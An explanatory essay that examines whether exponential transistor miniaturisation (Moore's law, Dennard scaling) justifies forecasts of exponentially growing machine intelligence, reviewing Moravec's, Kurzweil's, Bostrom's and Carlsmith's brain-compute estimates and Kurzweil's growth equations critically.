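# From Smaller Transistors to Smarter Machines: Does Exponential Miniaturisation Predict Exponential Growth in Intelligence?

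## The shrinking of transistors and the prediction drawn from it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. The chip industry roughly kept to this pace for about half a century, largely through miniaturisation, which means making the components on a chip smaller.

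Some forecasters, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, have argued from this trend that if computers keep gaining power at such a rate, machines will match human intelligence within decades and then far exceed it. Kurzweil uses "the singularity" for the period that follows, when change will be too fast for anyone to foresee. The argument depends on several separate claims, which are often all called "Moore's law".

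### Transistors and why their size matters

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The physicist Richard Jones describes the type used in modern chips in *Moore's Law, past and future*, an essay on his blog Soft Machines. Current runs through a silicon channel between two contacts. A thin layer of insulating oxide separates the channel from a metal electrode above it, called the gate, which controls whether current flows. A handful of these switches wired together can compute a logical "and" or "not", and thousands can add, multiply or store numbers.

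Manufacturers print many of these switches at once by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The cost of processing a wafer depends little on how many transistors the pattern contains. So if engineers halve both the length and the width of a transistor, four fit where one did, and each costs about a quarter as much. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also switched faster.

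### Moore's two forecasts

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, started from cost. A chip with very few components wastes its packaging, while a chip with very many is likely to contain a defect that ruins it, so the cost per component is lowest at some number in between. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, said that it had been doubling roughly every year, and expected 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his trend line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964. One component in 1959, doubled every year, gives 65,536 in 1975.

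This forecast did not require smaller transistors, although Moore's law later came to stand for shrinking them. Moore calculated that the dimensions already in use allowed 500 components per linear inch, or 250,000 per square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. The industry needed to pack components more closely and reduce defects.

Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines and spacings had raised density about 32-fold. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that left less of the surface unused. The three factors multiply to 64,000, or about sixteen doublings, and on Moore's figures shrinkage accounted for five of them. He thought the gains from such cleverness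 were nearly exhausted, so he forecast that the pace would slow to one doubling every two years by the end of the decade, and this version of the prediction became the standard one.

The calculation has problems. Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the memory chip behind the 1975 figure held 16,384 bits, while the calculation counts it as about 64,000 components. Mollick (2006), a historian of the law, adds that this kind of memory failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed it, and that the slowdown Moore expected within five years came almost at once. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 later memory chips and found a doubling time of 26 months. Intel's processors were less regular. Tuomi finds that their doubling time was about 22 months in the first decade and closer to 33 months after that.

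Tuomi's conclusion that Moore's law was never valid seems too strong for the version with a two-year doubling time over the long run. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling that number every two years gives about 52 million in 2000. The Pentium 4, released that year, had 42 million, which is a small difference after more than fourteen doublings.

### Exponential growth and the curves that resemble it

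Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If N₀ is the starting amount and T the doubling time, the amount after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into the equation of a straight line. Charts of Moore's law therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by ten instead of adding a fixed amount. Exponential growth appears on these charts as a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter and is easy to extend with a ruler.

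Exponential growth can be slow, although everyday speech uses "exponential" to mean "fast". A post on the singularity from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out like an exponential but levels off at a ceiling. With K for the ceiling, its formula is

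N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

While N is far below K, the 1 at the front of the denominator makes almost no difference, and the formula is very nearly exponential.

In hyperbolic growth the doubling times shrink, and they shrink so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose that the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times are then 2, 1.8, 1.62 years and so on. Infinitely many of them add up to only 20 years. (Double exponential growth also speeds up, since its exponential rate itself rises exponentially, but it stays finite at every date.)

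The table shows an invented case in which all three quantities start at 1 with a doubling time of two years. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 15.8 | 16 | 29 |
| 12 | 60 | 64 | 415 |
| 16 | 204 | 256 | about 40,000 |
| 20 | 506 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 24 | 804 | 4,096 | no value |

At year 4 the three columns differ by less than 10%, and real data scatter far more than that. Tuomi found one Intel chip about 70% below an exponential fitted to the series. The logistic and exponential columns are still within about 6% of each other at year 12, although the ceiling is only four doublings away. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore weak evidence about where the line will be a decade later, and choosing between the curves requires some further reason.

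### Kurzweil's rate of shrinkage

Kurzweil put the rate of miniaturisation at a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade at Partisan Review's *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). After ten years a component is 5.6 times shorter and 5.6 times narrower, so the same area holds 5.6 × 5.6, or about 31, times as many. Five doublings would give 32, so transistor density doubles about every two years at this rate.

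That is the whole of Moore's law from shrinkage alone, with nothing left for larger chips or better layouts to contribute. It is a good deal faster than the rate in Moore's 1975 analysis, where finer dimensions took about sixteen years to yield a factor of 32. It is closer to what the industry was doing when Kurzweil spoke. Jones estimated the smallest possible area of a transistor in successive generations of chips, and for 1994 to 2002 he found that density doubled every 2.2 years, which works out at a factor of about 4.8 per linear dimension per decade. (The pace has since slackened, markedly so in the newest generation.)

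Kurzweil introduced miniaturisation as "another accelerating process", but a process that changes by the same factor every decade is exponential at a constant rate. The acceleration he had in mind was in computing power, which he discussed next. He told the symposium that he had expected a straight line when he plotted computing power on a logarithmic chart, but the line curved upward. Computing power had doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end.

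These two figures do not match. A doubling every two years multiplies transistor density by 32 in a decade, while a doubling every year multiplies computing power by 1,024. If both are right, something other than transistor density must have supplied the remaining factor of 32. Faster switching, larger chips, better designs and lower prices are all possible explanations, and each would need separate evidence that it can continue.

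### Three things called Moore's law

The jump from transistor density to computing power is easy to miss because people call both "Moore's law". Jones separates three senses of the term: the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, the growth in computing power and the fall in its cost, and the idea that technology in general changes at an exponential or faster rate.

Tuomi traces how the meaning of Moore's law changed. In the 1980s writers began to describe it as a doubling of transistors every 18 months. By the early 1990s it had become a doubling of microprocessor power, and later that decade a doubling of the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Moore protested that he had never said 18 months. The number apparently came from a colleague at Intel, who combined the two-year rule for transistors with the rise in clock frequency, the rate at which a chip steps through its operations.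 The estimate was for speed, but people applied it to transistor counts. Tuomi found the error on Intel's website in 2002; Intel's *Press Kit* on the law now gives the two-year figure. Starting from the same 2,250 transistors in 1971, an 18-month doubling time gives about 1.4 billion more transistors than the Pentium 4 had.

Each change of meaning brought in a new assumption. Processing power depends on what the transistors do and how quickly they do it, and a transistor count measures neither. The power of a whole computer depends on its memory, its other hardware and its software. Price depends on markets as well. Tuomi adds that any of the extended claims might still be true. But they need evidence that Moore's counts do not provide.

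Transistor counts can be a poor measure of computing power, as two Intel products show. Mollick cites the 486 processor, which carried out 20 million instructions per second in its 1989 version and 41 million in its 1991 version with the same number of transistors. According to Tuomi, the Celeron's transistor count rose from 7.5 million to 19 million within a few months in 1998, but the added transistors were memory that Intel had moved onto the chip, so the increase did not reflect a comparable gain in processing power.

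Extending the trend to technology in general is a larger step still. Jones thinks this is unhelpful because at any given time some technologies are speeding up while others stagnate or even go backwards. Kurzweil argues for the step explicitly. At the symposium he called Moore's law the "fifth paradigm" of computing, one method in a series, and argued that the series as a whole would keep growing exponentially after the chip had reached its limits. Elsewhere he uses the term more loosely. In a single talk, Kurzweil (2006) used "Moore's law" for information technologies doubling their power every year and, moments later, for the shrinking of transistors on a chip.

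### The inference in four links

Critics like to state the argument from chips to superhuman machines in a sentence. The biomedical engineer Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, offers a mock recipe: take exponential growth in electronics, add exponential growth in brain science, and extrapolate until humans have put themselves out of business. Stripped to the part that rests on hardware, the inference has four links:

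1. Components shrink, and computing power grows exponentially as a result.
2. This growth continues for as long as the forecast requires.
3. More computing power gives more intelligence.
4. Intelligence therefore grows exponentially as well.

Kurzweil extrapolated his curves to predict that a 1,000-dollar computer would have the processing capacity of a human brain by about 2020. He also told Partisan Review's audience that such capacity was necessary but not sufficient for recreating human intelligence. Loeb's recipe, too, includes brain science as a separate ingredient. The argument without these additions still deserves attention because even careful speakers revert to it. Later in the same symposium, Kurzweil summarised a line of reasoning in which biological intelligence is stuck at 10²⁶ calculations per second while non-biological intelligence grows exponentially. He then qualified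 the consequences for humanity, but not the use of calculations per second as the unit. If intelligence is measured in calculations per second, the last two links hold by definition.

With some other measure of intelligence, any one of the links can fail while the rest hold. Transistors could go on shrinking while computers barely speed up, for instance if the chips ran too hot to use all of them at full speed. Computing power could have grown exponentially for a century and still be on the lower half of an S-curve, in which case its growth would later slow. A very fast computer could lack any program that uses its speed to think. The last link can fail even if more computing power always produces more intelligence, because the two need not rise in proportion. If every doubling of computing power adds one point to some score of ability, and computing power doubles every two years, then exponential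 growth in computing power raises the score only linearly, by half a point a year.

If one step in this argument fails, machine intelligence could still grow exponentially because of better algorithms or because companies spend ever more on chips, but the shrinking of transistors would no longer be the reason to expect it.

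## The forecasters' argument and their growth model

The forecasters knew that a fast chip does not think by itself, so they combined the falling price of computing with an estimate of how much the brain computes, and gave reasons to expect suitable programs once the machines were cheap enough. Kurzweil also offered equations to explain why computing power grows exponentially and why that growth speeds up.

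### Computing power as the pacing factor

Moravec (1998) argues in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. Much of his evidence comes from his own field, robot vision. He measures speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. A program can follow a white line on a mottled background at 1 MIPS, patches of grey at 10 MIPS, and a road at 100 MIPS. He puts coarse three-dimensional awareness of the surroundings at 1,000 MIPS.

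He reads the history of AI in the same way. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers worked with machines of about 1 MIPS throughout, because they spent less on each machine as prices fell. He says the field "marked time" for those thirty years. The power available to a single program then rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across country. Chess was an exception, because computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines. Chess programs improved steadily for forty years, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

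Moravec calls miniaturisation the "keynote" of advancing computation. Smaller parts have less inertia, so they work faster and use less energy, and more of them fit into a given space. He traces this through the twentieth century, as gears gave way to small electrical contacts and then to bunches of electrons. The switches around the electrons shrank from vacuum tubes the size of a thumb to specks on a chip. Between 1940 and 1980 the computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold. By the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every 12 months.

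The economist Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed to a selection effect in the evidence. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because they thought processing speed limited progress there. They chose problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and progress on those problems need not follow hardware. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires both great speed and extensive knowledge. When Hanson pressed him, he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, but he held that computing power set the pace "under current circumstances". This is a weaker claim than a general law, because hardware can stop being the main limit once it is plentiful.

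### A number for the brain

To get a date from the trend in computing power, the forecasters needed to express the brain's capacity in the same units. Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it detects edges and motion in images, as robot programs do. The human retina makes about a million such detections per image and handles about ten images a second. A robot program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he put its capacity at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

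The last step is the weakest. *The Universal Robot* records that Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) used the same billion operations for the retina but only ten trillion (10¹³) for the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec explains that he first scaled up by the number of neurons and later switched to volume. That choice alone changed the answer tenfold. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, an essay that repeats the calculation, calls it "a risky extrapolation".

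Anders Sandberg, a researcher on computation and the brain, objected in the same peer commentary that the retina has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He also mistakenly thought that counting neurons would raise Moravec's figure by a factor of 10 or 100. On his numbers, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower the figure by a factor of 10 or 100. His separate estimate, based on the connections between groups of cortical neurons, was higher than Moravec's, at 10¹⁶ operations per second. Moravec answered that the error could go either way. He suggested that evolution may have made the retina unusually efficient because vision is so important, or that the need for transparency may have limited its efficiency.

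Moravec thought chess confirmed his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's specialised chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about one thirtieth of that estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one third or one three-hundredth would have been hard to rule out, so the agreement adds little support for his estimate.

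In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) counted connections instead, multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. He treated this as roughly an upper bound and Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower one.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) gave separate estimates for two levels of detail. He put the capacity needed to reproduce what each brain region does at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He estimated that simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection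 would take 10¹⁹, multiplying the same numbers of neurons and connections by 100 transactions per second and 1,000 calculations per transaction. This allows 100,000 calculations per second for each connection, compared with 200 in the 2001 estimate.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2020) reviewed such methods for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He measured computation in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. He estimated from the brain's mechanisms that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would plausibly be enough. He also considered the brain's energy supply, which limits how much it can compute if each operation requires a minimum amount of energy. He put less weight on scaling up from the retina because it differs from the rest of the brain. Overall,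 he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, and he gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain's abilities, given the right software, which may be very hard to write. The most efficient program might need far less, because it wouldn't have to work the way the brain does. A real computer would also need enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep its processors busy.

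### From a number to a date

If computing power doubles every T years, an error by a factor of k in the brain estimate moves the forecast by

T × log₂(k) years

A factor of 1,000 is just under ten doublings, so it moves the date by about 10 years if the doubling time is 12 months, 15 years if it is 18 months, and 20 years if it is two years.

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. On the low estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, supercomputers would match it between 2004 and 2008, depending on whether their speed doubled every 12 or 18 months. On the high estimate of 10¹⁷, they would match it between 2015 and 2024. Moravec asked instead when a computer costing about 1,000 dollars would match the brain, reasoning that nobody would use a 20-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. He predicted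 that home computers would do so before 2030. His estimate for the brain was 100 million MIPS, between 17 and 18 doublings from the 500 MIPS that a single program could use in 1998, which at 18 months per doubling gives a date of 2024.

Kurzweil fitted a curve to 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. With S for the calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys, his formula is

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

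The fraction is 3.4. For 2023 the exponent is 1.23, and 3.4 raised to that power is about 4.505. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16.03, so S is about 10¹⁶. The same steps for 2026 give 17.04, or about 10¹⁷, so the formula implies a tenfold gain in three years. The doubling time of S falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and about ten and a half months in 2026.

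The table gives the first year in which 1,000 dollars would buy each amount of computing power. The last column starts from the formula's value for 2000 but then assumes a constant doubling time of two years. An instruction, a calculation and a FLOP each count as one operation here, which is crude.

| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every two years from 2000 |
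|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 2014 | 2024 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2017 | 2031 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 2020 | 2038 |
| Kurzweil, function of each region | 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2044 |
| Bostrom, upper estimate | 10¹⁷ | 2026 | 2051 |
| Kurzweil, every neuron and connection | 10¹⁹ | 2032 | 2064 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% that more is needed | 10²¹ | 2037 | 2078 |

Kurzweil wrote that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years. His formula supports this, since raising the required figure from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ delays the date by nine years. But using the two-year doubling time moves the date for 10¹⁶ by 21 years, so uncertainty about future growth matters more here than a thousandfold uncertainty about the brain. If growth stops too early, computers will never reach the required figure.

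The upward bend in the curve makes little difference to the forecast for a single brain. If growth had continued at the formula's pace for 2000, with a doubling every 1.2 years, 1,000 dollars would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2026 instead of 2023. The bend matters more for later forecasts. Kurzweil estimated the capacity of the whole human race at about 10²⁶ calculations per second, counting ten billion brains, and expected 1,000 dollars to buy that much around 2049. Without further acceleration, that would happen in about 2066.

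The constant 11.00 in the formula determines how sharply the curve bends, and changing it can affect forecasts for the 2050s much more than the fit to the twentieth century. If it were 20, and the other two numbers were adjusted to keep the values for 1900 and 2000 the same, the new curve would stay within a factor of about nine of the old one throughout the twentieth century, with the largest gap in the 1950s. Computing power per dollar rose by more than a factor of 10¹⁴ over that century. But the new curve would reach 10¹⁶ seven years later than the old one, and 10²⁶ almost eighteen years later.

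The unit also changes where the data end and the forecast begins. From 2000, Kurzweil assumed that computers would mostly do the simple calculations of neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. He equated this factor with about six years of progress. Carlsmith's 2020 figures for one graphics processor come to about 10¹³ FLOP/s per 1,000 dollars, roughly a hundredth of the formula's value for that year.

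### Where the software would come from

Kurzweil writes in his essay that capacity is "a necessary but not sufficient condition", as he had told Partisan Review's audience. A computer as powerful as a brain, or a nation of brains, would not automatically have human abilities. It would also need the right organisation and content, which he calls the software of intelligence.

Kurzweil's main plan for getting that software was to copy it from the brain. Researchers could freeze a brain shortly before or after death and scan it in very thin slices, recording every neuron and connection. Scanners that work from outside the skull would also keep improving. He expected that by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells could travel through the capillaries of a living brain and map it from within. He also expected the speed and resolution of scanning to grow exponentially, so the plan depends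 on the same kind of trend as his hardware forecast.

He also described a second route, in which large neural networks combined with other methods would learn from text. He predicted that computers would read with understanding by the second decade of the century and could then work through all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. This route is much closer than brain scanning to how today's language models came about.

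Bostrom also looked to neuroscience, but he argued that builders of AI would need only the brain's learning rules and its rough initial structure, because the cortex seems to acquire most of its specialised circuits through experience. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use the visual cortex to read Braille. He drew on this evidence and the field's recent progress to make what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, or by 2012.

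Bostrom noted that whales and dolphins have much larger cortices than humans but no comparable capacity for abstract thought and language, which is a problem for anyone who equates size with intelligence. He suggested that a fairly simple difference, perhaps an inborn drive to learn abstract relationships, might explain this. If so, the missing feature could be easy to add, but more processing power would not provide it.

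With machine learning, hardware is now used to create programs as well as to run them. Carlsmith observes that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. Training can take far more computation than running the finished program, however. One image-recognition network in his report uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A computer that could run a program equal to the brain might not be nearly powerful enough to train one, and the brain estimates above cover only running it.

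The forecasters expected a machine that reached human level to surpass it soon afterwards. Bostrom gave the simplest reason: if hardware doubles in speed after 18 months, the same program thinks twice as fast. After several doublings, the program would be what he called "weak superintelligence", a mind with roughly human abilities that works much faster. Kurzweil stressed that a person must spend years learning French, whereas one machine can copy a learned skill to billions of others.

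Bostrom was the more cautious of the two about the trend. He thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and that forecasters looking further ahead would have to examine directly what is physically possible. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had presented a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the century without denying the case against it. He put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

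### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil supports his extrapolation with an explanation, the law of accelerating returns, which he applies to biological evolution as well as to technology. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses, so progress speeds up. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into improving it, which adds a second level of exponential growth. The law applies to the whole succession of computing methods, not only to the chip.

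The 2005 appendix turns this into a small model. V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to this knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which W grows. Putting the first equation into the second gives

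dW/dt = c₁c₂W

Knowledge now grows in proportion to itself, so the solution is exponential, with W₀ for the starting value:

W = W₀ × e^(c₁c₂t)

V is proportional to W and so grows at the same rate. This is the plain Moore's-law pattern with a constant doubling time.

To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds the resources that society spends on computation. He calls them N and assumes that they grow exponentially as well, so that N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge then grows in proportion to N times V, the total computing power in use:

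dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ × e^(c₄t) × W

Dividing both sides by W shows that the percentage growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂c₃ × e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. Integrating, with A for a constant, gives

W = A × exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t))

There is now an exponential inside an exponential, so growth is doubly exponential.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay has a faulty version of this step. He writes the result as an exponential in t raised to a power that is also proportional to t, and calls it a double exponential. But the two exponents multiply to give t², so the growth rate rises only linearly. The appendix has the correct form.

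The correct form also matches the fitted formula, where an exponentially growing term determines the logarithm of S, so the formula can be used to check the mechanism. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to N. The growth rate in the fitted formula rises 3.4-fold in a hundred years, so N must also have risen 3.4-fold, or about 1.2% a year. Kurzweil put the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. The model therefore implies about 300 billion dollars a year in 1905, when the machines on his chart were the electromechanical calculators of the US census.

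Spending on computation must have grown far more than that. Either knowledge did not grow in proportion to total computing power, or something else held it back just enough to hide the effect. The formula may still describe past computing prices well, but the model's growth in resources does not explain why the formula's curve bends.

Stronger feedback makes growth hyperbolic. Kurzweil considers the general equation

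dW/dt = W^a

If W starts at 1 and a is greater than 1, the solution is

W = (1 − (a − 1)t)^(−1/(a − 1))

The bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(a − 1), and W becomes infinite at that moment. With a = 2, the solution is 1/(1 − t).

Any exponent above 1 makes the quantity infinite in a finite time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes the exponent as (n + 1)/n and finds that the quantity becomes infinite at t = n, so an exponent closer to 1 only delays this. An exponent of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and with an exponent below 1 the percentage growth rate falls over time. For example, a quantity with an initial doubling time of one year becomes infinite after 14.4 years if the exponent is 1.1. Over the same period it grows about 22,000-fold if the exponent is 1 and about 1,000-fold if it is 0.9.

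Kurzweil rejects the infinite case because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the past data look doubly exponential to him. His "singularity" is therefore not a mathematical one. The finite-resources objection also applies to endless exponential growth. However, the limit may be far off, and Kurzweil did not expect computing to approach it this century.

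He offers another way to reach double exponential growth without infinity. If the value of a network with n members is proportional to n × log(n), he argues, a similar term belongs in the equation for knowledge:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

Kurzweil gives the solution as exp(e^t), but that solves the equation without the first W. The full solution is exp(Ce^t − 1), where C depends on the starting value. Both are doubly exponential, so the error is harmless. But the only argument for the extra term is an analogy with the internet.

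Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes the same threshold at an exponent of 1 in economic models of knowledge. Some economists accept only an exponent of exactly 1, which gives exponential growth. They find it implausible that knowledge would become infinite at a finite future date, as it does with a higher exponent, or that it started from nothing at a finite past date, as it does with a lower one. Sandberg replies that a model can describe the present without holding for all time. Other factors can intervene before knowledge becomes infinite, so the infinity in the formula may be a sign that the pattern of growth will change.

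### Testing the assumptions

Intelligence does not appear in any of these equations. W is only the knowledge that goes into designing and building computers, and V is computing power for a given price. Kurzweil nevertheless concludes that machine intelligence will exceed the biological kind by a factor of billions before 2050. His figures can yield such a factor, since at 10²⁶ calculations per second for 1,000 dollars, a trillion dollars buys 10³⁵, which is a billion times his figure for all human brains. But this compares numbers of calculations, and it applies to intelligence only if software has already made those calculations as useful as the brain's.

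Kurzweil considers the assumption that V is proportional to W conservative, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. If a better circuit and a better processor design each double performance, together they quadruple it. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) starts from this idea. Each added unit of knowledge multiplies miniaturisation, and with it computer speed, by a fixed factor, so V = e^W. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially.

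This gives Moore's law without any feedback from computers to knowledge. The past trend in computing power therefore fits both Kurzweil's account, in which knowledge grows exponentially, and Moravec's, in which it grows only linearly. We cannot tell from the price of computing which is right.

Moravec then assumes that computers do the research, so that knowledge grows at a rate equal to V. This makes V infinite at a finite date. The same happens if humans keep working alongside the machines, or if he weakens V = e^W by replacing W with its square root or fourth root. Even so, he considers V = e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through a growing store of it may take more and more computation. If V = W instead, growth is again exponential.

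The other proportionality, between computing power and the growth of knowledge, is at least as doubtful. For most of the period Kurzweil's curve covers, people designed computers, using machines as tools. Doubling computing power did not double the number of engineers or chip factories. Hal Finney, a programmer, objected to this type of model in a mailing-list exchange headed *Re: Hans Moravec*. He expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. One participant complained in reply that such exercises were attempts to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

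Weakening both proportionalities shows how much depends on them. Suppose that

V = c₁W^α

dW/dt = c₂V^β

With α = β = 1, this is the original model. If α is below 1, each doubling of knowledge less than doubles computing power. If β is below 1, each doubling of computing power less than doubles the rate of discovery. Together the equations give dW/dt = c × W^p, where c is a constant and p = α × β. If either α or β is below 1 and the other is no greater than 1, p is below 1.

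With this change, W no longer grows exponentially when resources are constant. It eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/(1 − p)), a fixed power of time, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If p = 0.9, W grows as the tenth power of time. This is fast at first, but each doubling takes about 7% of the time already elapsed, or about one year after 14 years and ten years after 140.

If resources grow exponentially, exponential growth does survive, but double exponential growth does not. Let knowledge grow in proportion to (NV)^β, where N again grows at the rate c₄. In the long run V then grows exponentially at the rate

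c₄ × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.5, computing power per dollar grows at the same rate as spending. With p = 0.8 it grows four times as fast, and with p = 0.9 nine times as fast. This version avoids the absurd spending figure for 1905 because a large rise in spending is compatible with a steady exponential. It also makes the exponential depend on investment, so if spending levels off, computing power per dollar grows only as a power of time.

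The infinite result also disappears whenever p is at most 1 and resources stay finite. But if knowledge multiplies computing power as in Moravec's V = e^W, then dW/dt is proportional to e^(βW), and W still becomes infinite at a finite date for any β above zero. Diminishing returns to computing power in research would then only delay that date, and only diminishing returns in how knowledge improves computers could prevent the infinite result.

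## From smaller transistors to the computing power AI uses

In Moravec's equation V = e^W, miniaturisation and computer speed rise together. They did so for about three decades because smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. That stopped in the mid-2000s. AI chips have since become thousands of times faster and AI developers use far more of them, but smaller transistors account for only a small part of this growth in computing power.

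### Dennard scaling and its end

In 1974 IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues published rules for shrinking transistors without making the chip hotter. Engineers divide the operating voltage and every dimension of the transistor, including the thickness of its oxide layer, by the same factor k. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same and the device works as before.

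Each transistor now covers 1/k² of its old area, so density rises by k². Switching a transistor means charging its gate. The gate's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the oxide, so capacitance falls to (1/k²)/(1/k), or 1/k. The charge required is capacitance times voltage, which falls to 1/k² of the old amount, while the current that delivers it falls to 1/k. Charging the gate therefore takes 1/k of the time, and the chip can run k times as fast.

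Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so the energy per switch falls to 1/k³ of its former value. The transistor switches k times as often, so its power falls to 1/k². The same area holds k² times as many transistors, so the heat per unit area does not change.

If lengths shrink by about 30% per generation, k is √2. Density then doubles, clock frequency rises by 41%, and the number of switches per second in a given area rises 2.8-fold. With a new generation every two years, the number of switches per second doubles every 16 months, close to the 18-month figure that people wrongly attached to transistor counts. Jones, on Soft Machines, puts the actual growth of computer power at 50% a year from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, or a doubling roughly every 20 months.

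The rules failed because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor conducts once the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and it switches quickly only if the operating voltage is well above that threshold. Lowering the operating voltage without losing speed therefore means lowering the threshold too. But a transistor leaks some current even when it is off. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, this leakage rises tenfold for every 60 millivolts or so that the threshold falls, and in real ones it rises a little less steeply. The thermal motion of electrons sets the ideal figure, and making transistors smaller does not improve it. Lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt can raise leakage nearly fifty-fold. Rambus, a designer of memory interface chips, explains that once neither voltage could be lowered further, a new generation could no longer deliver its full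 gain in speed within the same power budget.

The table shows the effect of one shrink by a factor k, with and without the fall in voltage.

| | Voltage falls by k, clock k times faster | Voltage fixed, clock k times faster | Voltage fixed, clock unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | k² | k² | k² |
| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | 1/k | 1/k |
| Heat per unit area | unchanged | k² | k |

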